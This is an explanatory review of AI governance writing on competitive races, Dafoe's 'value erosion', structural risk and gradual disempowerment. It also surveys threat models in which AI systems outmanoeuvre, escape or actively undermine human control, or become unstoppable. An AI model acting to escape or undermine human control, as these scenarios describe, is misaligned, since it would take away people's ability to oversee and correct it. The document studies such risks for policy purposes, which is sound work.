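Dafoe had already listed this possibility in August 2018, in a research agenda for the young field of AI governance. He wrote it to help researchers find useful questions, which fill much of its roughly 50 pages. They cover what AI might be able to do, how companies and governments will compete over it, and what institutions people would build if they could cooperate. Dafoe compares the work to planning a city, which requires knowing the price and strength of steel, what the developers and residents want, and what a good city would look like.

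The agenda concentrates on extreme risks, though Dafoe cautions that this does not mean he thinks them probable. To explain the urgency, he imagines a leading laboratory concluding, a year after he writes, that a major effort would give it superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months. These abilities might be in persuasion, cyber operations, military strategy or AI research itself. He wants people to work out in advance what to advise such a laboratory and its government.

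### Four sources of catastrophe

Dafoe describes four ways advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. Lie detection, autonomous weapons and sensors everywhere could help leaders build a totalitarian state that is very hard to remove. AI could start a war between great powers by giving an advantage to whoever strikes first, or by making a crisis escalate faster than people can manage. Superhuman systems that are not fully aligned with human values could cause extinction or some other permanent loss. Finally, "even if we escape the previous three acute risks", competition could cause what Dafoe calls *value erosion*.

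In value erosion, each competitor repeatedly faces a steep trade-off between pursuing its final values, the things it wants for their own sake, and adapting to the competition to gain power and wealth. Suppose a country cares about privacy, but its rivals build better AI by collecting more data about their citizens. If the country relaxes its privacy laws, it catches up, but only until its rivals relax theirs further. It then faces the same choice again, with less privacy than before.

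Dafoe described all four dangers as negative externalities, because they harm people other than those who cause them. He thought the right institutions could greatly reduce the dangers and perhaps eliminate them. The term "externality" fits value erosion less well than the other three, since the competitors themselves give up what they value. A reader raised a similar difficulty two years later.

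### The two roles of competition

Competition makes misalignment more likely because safety measures probably take time and money that a developer in a race cannot spare. In value erosion, competition causes the harm directly.

A reliable alignment method that was easy to apply would therefore remove the first danger but not value erosion, which might even speed up, since competitors could adopt systems sooner if they trusted them.

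How much a race adds to the risk of misalignment depends on how much safety adds to the cost of development. According to Dafoe, optimists think that preventing a catastrophe would add 1 to 10 percent to the cost of developing a system, people in the middle think 10 to 100 percent, and pessimists think more than 100 percent. Suppose safety mainly takes extra time, a system takes 20 months to build, and the leader is six months ahead. Precautions that add 10 percent would take two months, and the leader would still be ahead. Precautions that add 50 percent would take ten months, and the leader would lose first place before finishing them.

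In *Governing the AI Revolution*, an earlier set of slides, Dafoe also asked whether developers can do safety work alongside the rest of a project or only at the end. Safety work done in parallel costs the leader money but causes little delay, while work that has to wait until the system exists uses up the lead, as in Bostrom's example of a control method that takes six months to finish.

People who agree about the cost may still disagree about how companies will behave. Some expect a few survivable accidents to lead to lawsuits, regulation and customer pressure that make companies take enough care. Others expect companies to take too little care because they are overconfident and want profit and power. Dafoe thought the pessimistic view was most likely to be right if reckless development gave no warning before a disaster.

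### Whether value erosion means losing control

Dafoe uses the term "value erosion" only once in the agenda, for the loss of whatever competitors give up to gain power. Those that adapt end up with more power, and the competitors decide for themselves at every step, so the term does not mean here that humans lose control.

Other passages in the agenda come closer to describing a loss of human influence. Dafoe expects workers' share of national income to shrink as AI approaches human level. He worries that countries will compete to tax companies lightly and put investors' needs first, which would be a race to the bottom on welfare. He also notes that a dictator with autonomous weapons would no longer need the consent of soldiers. In each case, ordinary people lose money or power to other people, and the AI systems remain under human control. Dafoe also discusses systems that might outmanoeuvre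 human control, but he treats this as a problem of AI safety rather than of competition.

Value erosion would become gradual loss of control if the things competitors gave up included human decision-making, as when a company hands its strategy to an AI system to keep up with its rivals. Dafoe's definition allows for this case, but he does not mention it.

His earlier work suggests why he put the emphasis elsewhere. In a 2018 podcast interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he described his master's thesis on how far technology determines the shape of a society. One of its cases was 19th-century Japan, whose Tokugawa rulers wanted to keep the country as it was, largely closed to foreigners. Then an American fleet under Commodore Perry arrived to demand trade. Japan went on governing itself but could no longer choose isolation. Dafoe concluded that military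 and economic competition limit a people's ability to build the society they want.

### What makes a competition a race

Dafoe considers a competition over technology a race when the competitors gain a great deal from being ahead of one another. Two hospitals with better diagnostic software both benefit, whichever has the better version, but a fighter aircraft is worth much less if the enemy's is superior. Competitors in a race then have strong incentives to sacrifice other things for a better chance of being ahead.

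Dafoe names safety, transparency, accountability and democracy among the things competitors might sacrifice. For example, a company that publishes its reasons for releasing a system may inform its rivals as well as the public, and a government that puts a military programme to a vote has to wait for the result. This is the mechanism of value erosion, although Dafoe does not use the term here. He pays special attention to safety because he suspects that great caution before deployment may be close to necessary and sufficient for making advanced AI safe. A race pushes competitors to be less cautious than would be best.

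Dafoe gave more examples in *Artificial Intelligence*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode that accompanied the agenda. Countries with strict privacy rules may struggle to produce a leading AI company. Armed forces may drop their ethical guidelines for autonomous weapons. A company that rushes a self-driving car to market may cause fatal accidents, and if attackers can take over the whole fleet at once, it may also have created a weapon of mass destruction. The competitors can be individual researchers who fear losing credit for a discovery, firms that fear losing a market, or states that fear losing jobs, tax revenue or military strength.

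Dafoe shared Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's concern that talk of a race could start one. He pointed out to Wiblin and Harris that a government that sees little military value in AI may still have to respond if it thinks its rival sees more. He was particularly concerned about the attention given to Putin's remark that the leader in AI would rule the world. Putin had made it off the cuff, on a television programme where he commented on students' science projects. He had added that Russia would share its AI with the world, but news reports concentrated on the remark about ruling it.

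### Whether close races are the most dangerous

Dafoe considered it plausible that a race is more dangerous when the leader's margin is smaller, but he asked whether this holds generally. Armstrong and colleagues had found in their 2013 model that smaller margins increased the danger when the teams knew one another's capabilities. If close races are the most dangerous, leading developers should arguably keep their capabilities from spreading.

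As a counterexample, Dafoe cites *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, a 2004 paper by the economist Johannes Hörner, which models a race that is most intense when the competitors are far apart. This could happen if a leader with a comfortable margin tried harder to put its rival out of contention for good, while two level firms expected any lead to be brief.

However, competing harder does not necessarily make a race more dangerous. A leader that is two years ahead can work at full speed and still spend six months on testing. Hörner's model therefore casts doubt on the idea that competitors always try hardest when they are close, but it does not show that a wide gap makes them less safe. Dafoe later addressed danger more directly in a 2022 model with Stafford and Trager, in which a closer race can be more or less dangerous depending on whether the state that is behind would gamble on a risky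 technology.

### Ways out of a race

Dafoe arranges the possible remedies by how formal they are. Norms can arise without anyone explicitly agreeing to them, but they tend to be crude. Treaties can specify what each side must do, though they require more cooperation to negotiate. Institutions such as the World Trade Organization can also settle unclear cases, check compliance and sometimes enforce it.

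He describes four kinds of international body, each with more power than the one before.

| Model | Powers |
|---|---|
| Safety agency | Sets standards, so that everyone knows what counts as compliance |
| World Trade Organization or International Atomic Energy Agency | Also rules on violations and authorises states to impose sanctions |
| Enforcement body | Has enough power to enforce the rules itself |
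| Atomic Development Authority | Develops the dangerous technology itself, as a monopoly |

Dafoe thought a safety agency was feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. The most powerful model for one comes from American proposals of 1946 to put nuclear technology under international control. Those proposals failed, but Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that he largely blamed Stalin, so he did not consider the failure a clean test of the idea. He did think AI would be harder to control this way. The planners of 1946 could identify steps in nuclear production that were dangerous in themselves, whereas people can often move a powerful AI system from a harmless task to a harmful one.

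Dafoe expected cooperation to be more likely when the parties stand to gain a lot from it and trust each other. He thought it would also help if they agreed on the terms, could verify compliance quickly, would lose little if the other side cheated, and would gain little by cheating themselves. He thought AI did badly on most of these conditions. He was more hopeful that the parties would come to see how much they stood to lose, and he thought new technology might make verification easier. He also considered relations between China and the West cooperative by the standards of earlier arms races. That judgement looks optimistic beside the rivalry Rendall and colleagues described in 2026.

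A common safety standard could prevent developers from skimping on alignment, but it would do little about value erosion, because a company could use a perfectly safe system to outcompete rivals that treated their workers better. Stopping value erosion requires an agreement that covers whatever competitors are giving up. Dafoe asks, for example, whether countries could negotiate a global tax system to stop them from undercutting each other.

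A body with a monopoly on advanced AI would end the race, but it might also become the totalitarian power that Dafoe listed among his four catastrophes. He saw a tension between security, which may require surveillance and central control, and the freedom of people and states to run their own affairs.

### From safety to any human value

Dafoe stated the idea of value erosion more fully in a 2020 essay on AI governance. Competition leads decision-makers to cut corners when safety conflicts with performance, and he argued that it can also erode any other human value that conflicts with performance. He gave privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopolies as examples of values that global economic competition may already be eroding.

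Dafoe then went further than he had in 2018, writing that competition could in the long run favour countries, companies or autonomous AIs that lock in bad values. He linked this to Bostrom's 2004 essay and to *The Age of Em*, in which the economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy of copied human minds. Dafoe thought Hanson's world would lose most things of value that did not help anyone compete.

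The 2020 essay's version is closer to a loss of human control. Competitors in the 2018 agenda give up their values to survive, whereas in the 2020 essay those that keep their values may disappear while others multiply. If the survivors were autonomous AIs, people would have lost control even though no machine had seized it. Dafoe observed that in Hanson's scenario machines displace biological humans economically without a single moment when a superintelligence takes over. But he still defined the harm as a loss of values, and human control was at most one of them.

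### An argument about externalities

One reader of the essay objected that competition often makes products safer, because customers pay more for safe cars and baby products and manufacturers advertise their safety. When competition does lower safety, the reader argued, it is usually because customers think the extra protection isn't worth the price. Another reader pointed out that car makers took decades to fit seat belts as standard. The first replied that customers had not wanted them, citing a figure that only 2 percent of Ford buyers had chosen seat belts as a $27 option.

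The objector agreed that competition would probably make AI less safe, but thought the reason was externalities. An unsafe AI system endangers people who neither built nor bought it. The objector argued that AI safety would not be a big problem if such a system threatened only its developers and their customers.

Dafoe replied that he had meant the safety of the developer, and perhaps of the world, rather than the safety of customers. Competition encourages precautions that also improve a product. He suggested using "safety" only for precautions that do nothing to help a competitor win. As competition intensifies, some competitors drop out, and the rest put more into winning and less into everything else they value.

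Dafoe measured competitive pressure by how much an extra investment improves a competitor's chance of winning. Suppose the prize is worth 100 million dollars. If spending another million raises a company's chance of winning by two percentage points, the gain is worth 2 million, and the company will spend the money. If the company is hopelessly behind, or the outcome is mostly luck, the same million might add only a tenth of a point, worth 100,000 dollars, and the company would do better to spend it on something else.

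Dafoe accepted that harm to outsiders can make a race much worse, but argued that competitors can harm themselves even without it. His example was the *all-pay auction*, in which every bidder pays and only the highest bidder wins. If two companies bid for the same $100 million prize, neither can settle on a fixed bid, because a rival that expected it could bid slightly more. In equilibrium, each picks a bid at random, with every amount from zero to $100 million equally likely. A bid of $30 million then wins 30 percent of the time, so it wins $30 million on average, exactly what it costs. The same is true of every other bid in the range, so neither company can gain by bidding differently.

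Each company bids 50 million on average, so together they spend as much as the prize is worth, and each can expect to gain nothing. If they agreed to bid nothing and toss a coin for the prize, each could expect 50 million. The bidding harms no outsiders, and each company pays only its own bid. Similarly, in the 2019 model by Han and colleagues, teams skip safety precautions even when a disaster would ruin only themselves.

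Dafoe added that a race has an externality of its own, because anything that improves one competitor's chance of winning reduces another's. The objector was therefore right that externalities cause the problem, provided they include the harm competitors do to one another. Making developers pay for all the damage they did to bystanders would deal with the harm the objector had in mind, but it would not stop developers from wasting their own resources, or sacrificing their own values, to get ahead of each other.

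### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave a much fuller account of how people could lose out even if no AI system malfunctioned. It argued that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because of voting and consumer choice, but also because they cannot run without people. Payments for labour have made up about 60 percent of the American economy for more than a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders.

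If AI did this work, economies and governments would have less reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them. They expect competition to drive the change. A firm that requires close human oversight will make decisions more slowly than its rivals, and a state that relies on people for its defence or administration may fall behind other states.

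People might grow richer for a while even as they lost influence. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy until they could no longer afford necessities. The authors believe this loss of influence could be permanent and could end in human extinction.

The 2025 paper's account has much in common with value erosion. In both, competitors make choices that each seem sensible, those that hold back lose ground, and aligning each AI system with its operator's goals does not solve the problem. The main difference is that Dafoe's competitors give up things they value to keep or gain power, whereas people in the 2025 paper give up power itself.

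Kulveit and colleagues also explain why the problem could spread. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to lobby governments and influence public opinion. Attempts to fix one part of the problem may make another worse. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. The problem also has causes other than competition. People may turn to AI companions because they are patient and affectionate, and students may stop learning skills they expect machines to take over.

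The paper cites Dafoe's 2015 article on technological determinism, but not his 2018 agenda or his 2020 essay. It cites the article for the argument that economic and military competition limits what societies can do, even if everyone is free to ignore it for a time. The paper therefore draws on the idea behind value erosion without using the term. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Bostrom and Hanson, two of the writers whose work Dafoe had linked to value erosion.

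Other writers soon brought the two ideas together. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) has an entry on value erosion that cites both Kulveit and colleagues and Dafoe's unpublished 2019 notes of that title. The entry describes people voluntarily handing influence to more competent AI systems until they have little control left, which is broader than Dafoe's 2018 definition. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar process as "erosion of control" and lists it as a form of loss of control. In its account, companies replace their managers with AI to avoid losing business, although nobody intends to surrender authority.

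People might notice what was happening and try to stop it, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that a country that limited AI to protect its people could fall behind. The most powerful economies might then be those whose people had the least influence. People could also try to protect themselves by owning the machines. Kulveit and colleagues respond with the example of the English landed aristocracy, who were rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. This shows that ownership does not guarantee power, but the aristocrats lost theirs to other people, and the economy still needed human workers.

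*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in accounts of this kind for all assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption is open to doubt because, if millions of people lost their incomes, there might be unrest, war or a collapse in spending, any of which could halt AI development before the loss of human influence became permanent.

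## The 2019 proposal to study structural risk

In February 2019, six months after publishing his research agenda, Dafoe published a short essay on the website Lawfare with Remco Zwetsloot, a doctoral student in political science at Yale. They argued that dividing the risks from AI into accidents and misuse overlooked how circumstances push competent, well-meaning people into dangerous choices. They proposed adding a *structural* perspective, which examines how AI and the incentives around it shape each other. A race to the bottom is a clear case of bad incentives, though the harm they expected from it was still an accident.

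### Why accidents and misuse were too narrow

By 2019, introductions to AI risk commonly divided it into misuse and accidents. *Misuse risk* comes from people who use AI unethically, for example to fake videos for political disruption or to build drones that find and bomb a target. *Accident risk* comes from AI systems that behave in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes.

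The ideas of misuse and accidents both draw attention to the last step before the harm. Someone worried about misuse wants to deter people who might misuse the technology or keep them from getting it. Someone worried about accidents wants more careful engineers and systems that are easier to understand. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the chain of causes was often much longer, which would give governments more places to intervene.

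The proposal's historical example was the European railway system of 1914. Because the timetables interlocked, a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped to cause a huge war that resulted largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty. The railways could have this effect without malfunctioning or being misused. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, so the example shows what a structural cause would look like but doesn't prove that the railways were one.

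### One careful developer among many

One way to tell whether a risk is structural is to ask whether it would remain if a single person or organisation behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assumed that in many situations the risk would remain. They compared these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose that each of ten companies has a 20 percent chance of releasing a dangerous system, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 89 percent. If one company becomes perfectly careful, the figure drops only to 87 percent. If a new law instead eases the pressure on all ten and cuts each company's chance to 5 percent, the figure drops to 40 percent.

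With only two companies, however, one company's reform would reduce the risk from 36 to 20 percent. The race models also have mixed results. One company's restraint achieves little in Gan's example, but in the 2013 model the risk can fall greatly if the closest challenger withdraws.

A race between a few leading developers may therefore fail the test, because one of them could make a large difference. The structural perspective is still useful here because it helps explain why none of them does.

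### How AI changes people's choices

Zwetsloot and Dafoe described two directions of influence. In the first, AI changes the situation in which people make decisions. Their main example was nuclear deterrence, which depends on each country being able to retaliate after a surprise attack. Countries protect this ability partly by hiding missiles and submarines, and AI might find them by processing far more data than people can.

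Suppose a country has ten submarines, and its rival has an even chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, the rival will find all ten only about one time in a thousand. If better tracking raises the chance for each submarine to 95 percent, the rival will find all ten about 60 percent of the time. In a crisis, the country might attack first for fear of losing its submarines, even though it only wanted to defend itself, and the resulting war need not involve any AI weapons.

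A similar problem could arise in cyber conflict. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, governments will have more reason to break into each other's networks before a crisis begins. A country that finds an intruder may not be able to tell whether the intruder is looking for warning of an attack or preparing one.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also gave economic and social examples. AI might favour large companies until a few dominate their markets, lead employers to replace workers with machines, or make personal data so cheap to collect and profitable to sell that privacy disappears. They did not estimate how likely any of these outcomes was. They described the nuclear scenario as illustrative and said its plausibility remained to be seen.

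None of these examples involves humans losing control to AI. Governments still decide whether to go to war, however much pressure they face. A monopoly gives power to its owners, and the loss of privacy gives it to whoever holds the data. Replacing workers comes closest, because later accounts of gradual disempowerment start there, but the essay mentions it only as a possible economic harm. Gradual loss of control would have fitted this part of the argument well, since it requires neither an accident nor misuse.

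### How existing pressures change AI

In the other direction, existing incentives affect how people build and use AI. The main example was a crash on the evening of 18 March 2018, when a test car running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona.

Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that later investigations had shown that the car detected Herzberg early enough for its emergency brakes to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched those brakes off. The engineers feared a car that braked too readily would look bad beside competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress Uber's new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

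On this account, better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressures. In 2018, seven current and former employees told Business Insider about similar pressure from above. They alleged that, despite many safety warnings, senior leaders were preoccupied with giving the chief executive a pleasant demonstration ride.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) ended its investigation nine months after the essay appeared, with the report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB complicated the essay's account by finding that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road, because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing cause.

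The braking was also more complicated than the essay suggested. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Uber had disabled Volvo's automatic brakes because their radar could interfere with Uber's sensors. Uber's software calculated only a second before impact that a collision was unavoidable. It then delayed braking for a second while it alerted the operator. Engineers had added this delay to keep the car from reacting violently to false alarms. At 39 miles per hour, a car travels about 17 metres in that time. Braking immediately could have made the impact less severe but, on this account, would not have prevented the crash.

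The crash therefore had technical and human causes as well as structural ones. It is also weak evidence of a race to the bottom, though there is stronger evidence of pressure inside the company. Uber's engineers may have worried about how their car compared with others, but none of these accounts reports that Uber cut its precautions because a rival had done so or might.

Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, described a race more directly when he said that the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and their "machine speed" put American forces at a disadvantage. Under those conditions, a government might deploy the weapons even if it knew they were prone to accidents.

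### Where racing fits

Racing belongs mainly to the second direction, in which incentives affect AI. When competition leads a developer to skip a test or a government to field an unreliable weapon, and the system then fails, the accident has a structural cause. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples are a car crash and the hazards of autonomous weapons. If the system were powerful enough, the accident could be a sudden loss of control, but they do not discuss that possibility.

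The first direction can help to start a race. They wanted researchers to ask, among other questions, whether a technology makes competition closer to winner-take-all. Alder and Birch, the two companies in the earlier example, cut their testing only when first place is worth much more than second. If AI widened that gap, it would give the companies more reason to cut testing, which would make AI less safe.

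Legislatures, regulators and courts can change such incentives for everyone within a country at once. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the biggest obstacle was usually that regulators lacked money and expertise. The problem is harder between countries because no legitimate authority governs them all. States would have to agree on what the problem is and what behavior is unacceptable, find ways to monitor compliance, and be able to punish violators.

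The essay therefore called for social scientists and historians to join the engineers and ethicists already working on AI policy, since many of them study how bad outcomes arise without anyone wanting them. It also encouraged people to start thinking about creating or adapting shared norms and institutions for AI while the world was relatively calm. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union offered some hope, because in both cases states that otherwise competed limited a shared danger, at least for a time.

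### A type of risk or a way of examining it

Other researchers took up the term but used it in different ways. If most AI disasters could have structural causes, it is unclear whether "structural risk" names a group of disasters or a way of studying all of them. Jess Whittlestone, an AI policy researcher, and a co-author tried to settle this in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They wrote that structure was first of all a perspective, so it would make no sense to ask what share of the risk to human existence was structural. It would be better to ask how much a particular risk depended on people's incentives.

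The proposal's examples show how accidents, misuse and structural risks overlap. The Uber crash was partly an accident and partly the product of bad incentives. If researchers publish a language model to improve their reputations, and someone uses it to spread misinformation, the misuse has a structural cause.

A third, new example came from stories of slow AI progress in which competent, well-intentioned people gradually hand control to AI systems because they cannot otherwise keep up economically or militarily. Whittlestone and a co-author noted that this could happen without incompetence or bad intent, so it need not be an accident or misuse. They listed it beside the Uber crash as an AI risk with structural causes. They therefore explained gradual loss of control by the same direction of influence as racing, from structural conditions to AI risk, although the 2019 essay had applied that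 direction to accidents.

In a later reply below the post, the co-author wrote that the category mostly introduced "unnecessary/confusing abstraction". Things can go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often because of all three. One could call a disaster structural if it was mostly due to incentives, but it would be unclear how much counts as "mostly". This objection is persuasive against using the term to count risks. It is weaker against the original essay, which was meant to get people to look for a cause they were neglecting and did not need sharp boundaries between the categories.

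### Whether "accident" lets developers off

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, wanted people to abandon the contrast between accidents and misuse. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post from January 2023, he wrote that most existential risk from AI was structural, like climate change. Hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

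On this view, "misuse" suggests that someone wanted the disaster, while "accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen it. Neither describes a company that knows its system may be dangerous and releases it to stay ahead of competitors. Krueger pointed to the law, which makes finer distinctions between harmful acts based on what a person wanted or knew.

| Legal category | The person's state of mind |
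|---|---|
| Intent | Wanted the harm |
| Oblique intent | Knew the harm would follow as a side effect |
| Recklessness | Knew it might follow |
| Negligence | Should have known it might follow |
| Accident | Had no reason to expect it |

A developer in a race will often fall somewhere in the middle of this scale. If it knows that shorter testing may cause a disaster, choosing to shorten testing counts as reckless, even if every competitor is doing the same.

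Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that calling a product's failure an "accident" does not excuse anyone. People blame Boeing for the crashes of its 737 MAX airliner even though they were accidents. Shah thought "structural" was more likely to suggest that nobody in particular had done wrong. Krueger called this a good point and accepted that there could be a rhetorical case against the word. But he worried that people who heard only about accidents would conclude that developers simply needed to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives that discourage care.

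Much of this dispute is about a word's connotations. Shah and Krueger could agree about everything a company had done and still disagree about what to call it. They also pointed out that responsibility is hard to assign. A company can be to blame for cutting its tests, but punishing it alone may do little if its rivals face the same pressure.

Steven Byrnes, another researcher, defended part of the division between accidents and misuse. Byrnes thought people needed a word to distinguish a system that kills everyone against its makers' wishes from one whose makers wanted that result, having found that newcomers often assumed the second when people were warning them about the first. But Byrnes agreed that accidents and misuse do not cover everything. If two countries each ordered an AI to win a war, and everyone died in the fighting, both systems might have done what their commanders asked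 without either side being obviously malicious.

Better alignment would not prevent that war. In the same discussion, David Johnston made the general point that solving the alignment problem seems to address accidents but not structural risk. Racing does not fit neatly into either category, because reliable alignment would prevent many of the accidents that races cause.

### Where later classifications put races

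In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) classified the ways AI might cause human extinction. They focused mainly on *prepotent* systems, whose effects on the world would be both transformative and unstoppable. They call a prepotent system "misaligned" if humanity could not survive its effects, though the term usually concerns the intentions of developers or users.

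They arranged the risks in two tiers. The first contains events in which such a system comes into use. Its developers may fail to recognise its power or its misalignment, lose control of its release, or release it deliberately. The system may also have no single developer. For example, one group might deploy a system that lacks an important ability, and another might publish an algorithm that supplies it. The system could then find the algorithm and become unstoppable, although neither group alone had built anything that dangerous.

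The second tier contains social conditions that make those events more likely, starting with "unsafe development races." Teams in a race may divert resources from safety and fail to notice that a system is dangerous. They also have less time to secure it against theft or accidental release. A military group that is losing might deploy it in desperation. In this scheme, racing can therefore lead to sudden loss of control.

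Critch and Krueger listed two slower dangers separately. In *economic displacement*, companies run entirely by AI outcompete human institutions, trade mainly with one another, and eventually sustain an economy that doesn't need people. Their resource use or pollution might then make the planet uninhabitable. In *enfeeblement*, people grow mentally or physically weaker because machines do so much for them, and may mismanage dangerous technology as a result. Competition is an important part of economic displacement, but Critch and Krueger use the term "race" only for developers who neglect safety.

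Because their subject was extinction, they also left out futures in which people survive but no longer flourish. They included a permanent loss of human influence only if it led to everyone's death.

They also warned that alignment research could intensify the race. If developers learn how to make one AI system serve one person reliably, they may be more willing to deploy powerful systems. The world could also end up with many obedient systems serving different people and no understanding of how those systems would interact. Stafford and colleagues found a related effect in their model, in which safer technology can lead states to take greater risks.

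Another classification, from 2023, listed AI races as one of four sources of catastrophe, alongside malicious use, poor safety within organisations and rogue AI. It connected races to both kinds of loss of control. A company in a hurry might neglect safety research and release a system that escaped human direction. Companies and armed forces might also hand decisions to AI to keep up with rivals, until people had little power left, even if no system acted against human direction. The meaning of "race" had widened to include competition over using AI as well as building it.

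The broader meaning has not replaced the older one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and *systemic risks*, which result from the widespread use of highly capable AI. Systemic risks resemble the harms in the first direction of the 2019 essay, but the report's chapter on them covers only work and human autonomy.

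Bengio and colleagues discuss competition in a chapter on why risks are hard to manage, treating it as an obstacle to safety rather than a separate type of risk. They describe a market failure in which companies that delay a release for further testing may lose customers to less cautious rivals. Governments may face a similar choice if they think other countries are not taking comparable precautions.

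The assessment connects competition to loss of control. It describes three things that would allow a severe loss of control: a system with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Competition directly affects the third, because an organisation in a hurry may give a system access to critical infrastructure or permission to act without first putting costly safeguards in place.

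In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues distinguish *active* loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from *passive* loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their control weakens. The section on loss of control deals with the active kind, which the classification places under malfunctions. They say the section on human autonomy partly covers scenarios similar to the passive kind.

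That section mostly concerns individuals. In one study, for example, clinicians became about 6 percent worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. Some researchers fear that such losses of skill could eventually leave people unable to oversee AI in critical sectors. Bengio and colleagues consider the wider effects highly speculative and say methods for measuring them are lacking. The section mentions pressure on organisations and governments to adopt AI quickly, but mainly as a reason they may not have time to study its effects. It does not examine whether competition could make the loss of human control impossible to reverse.
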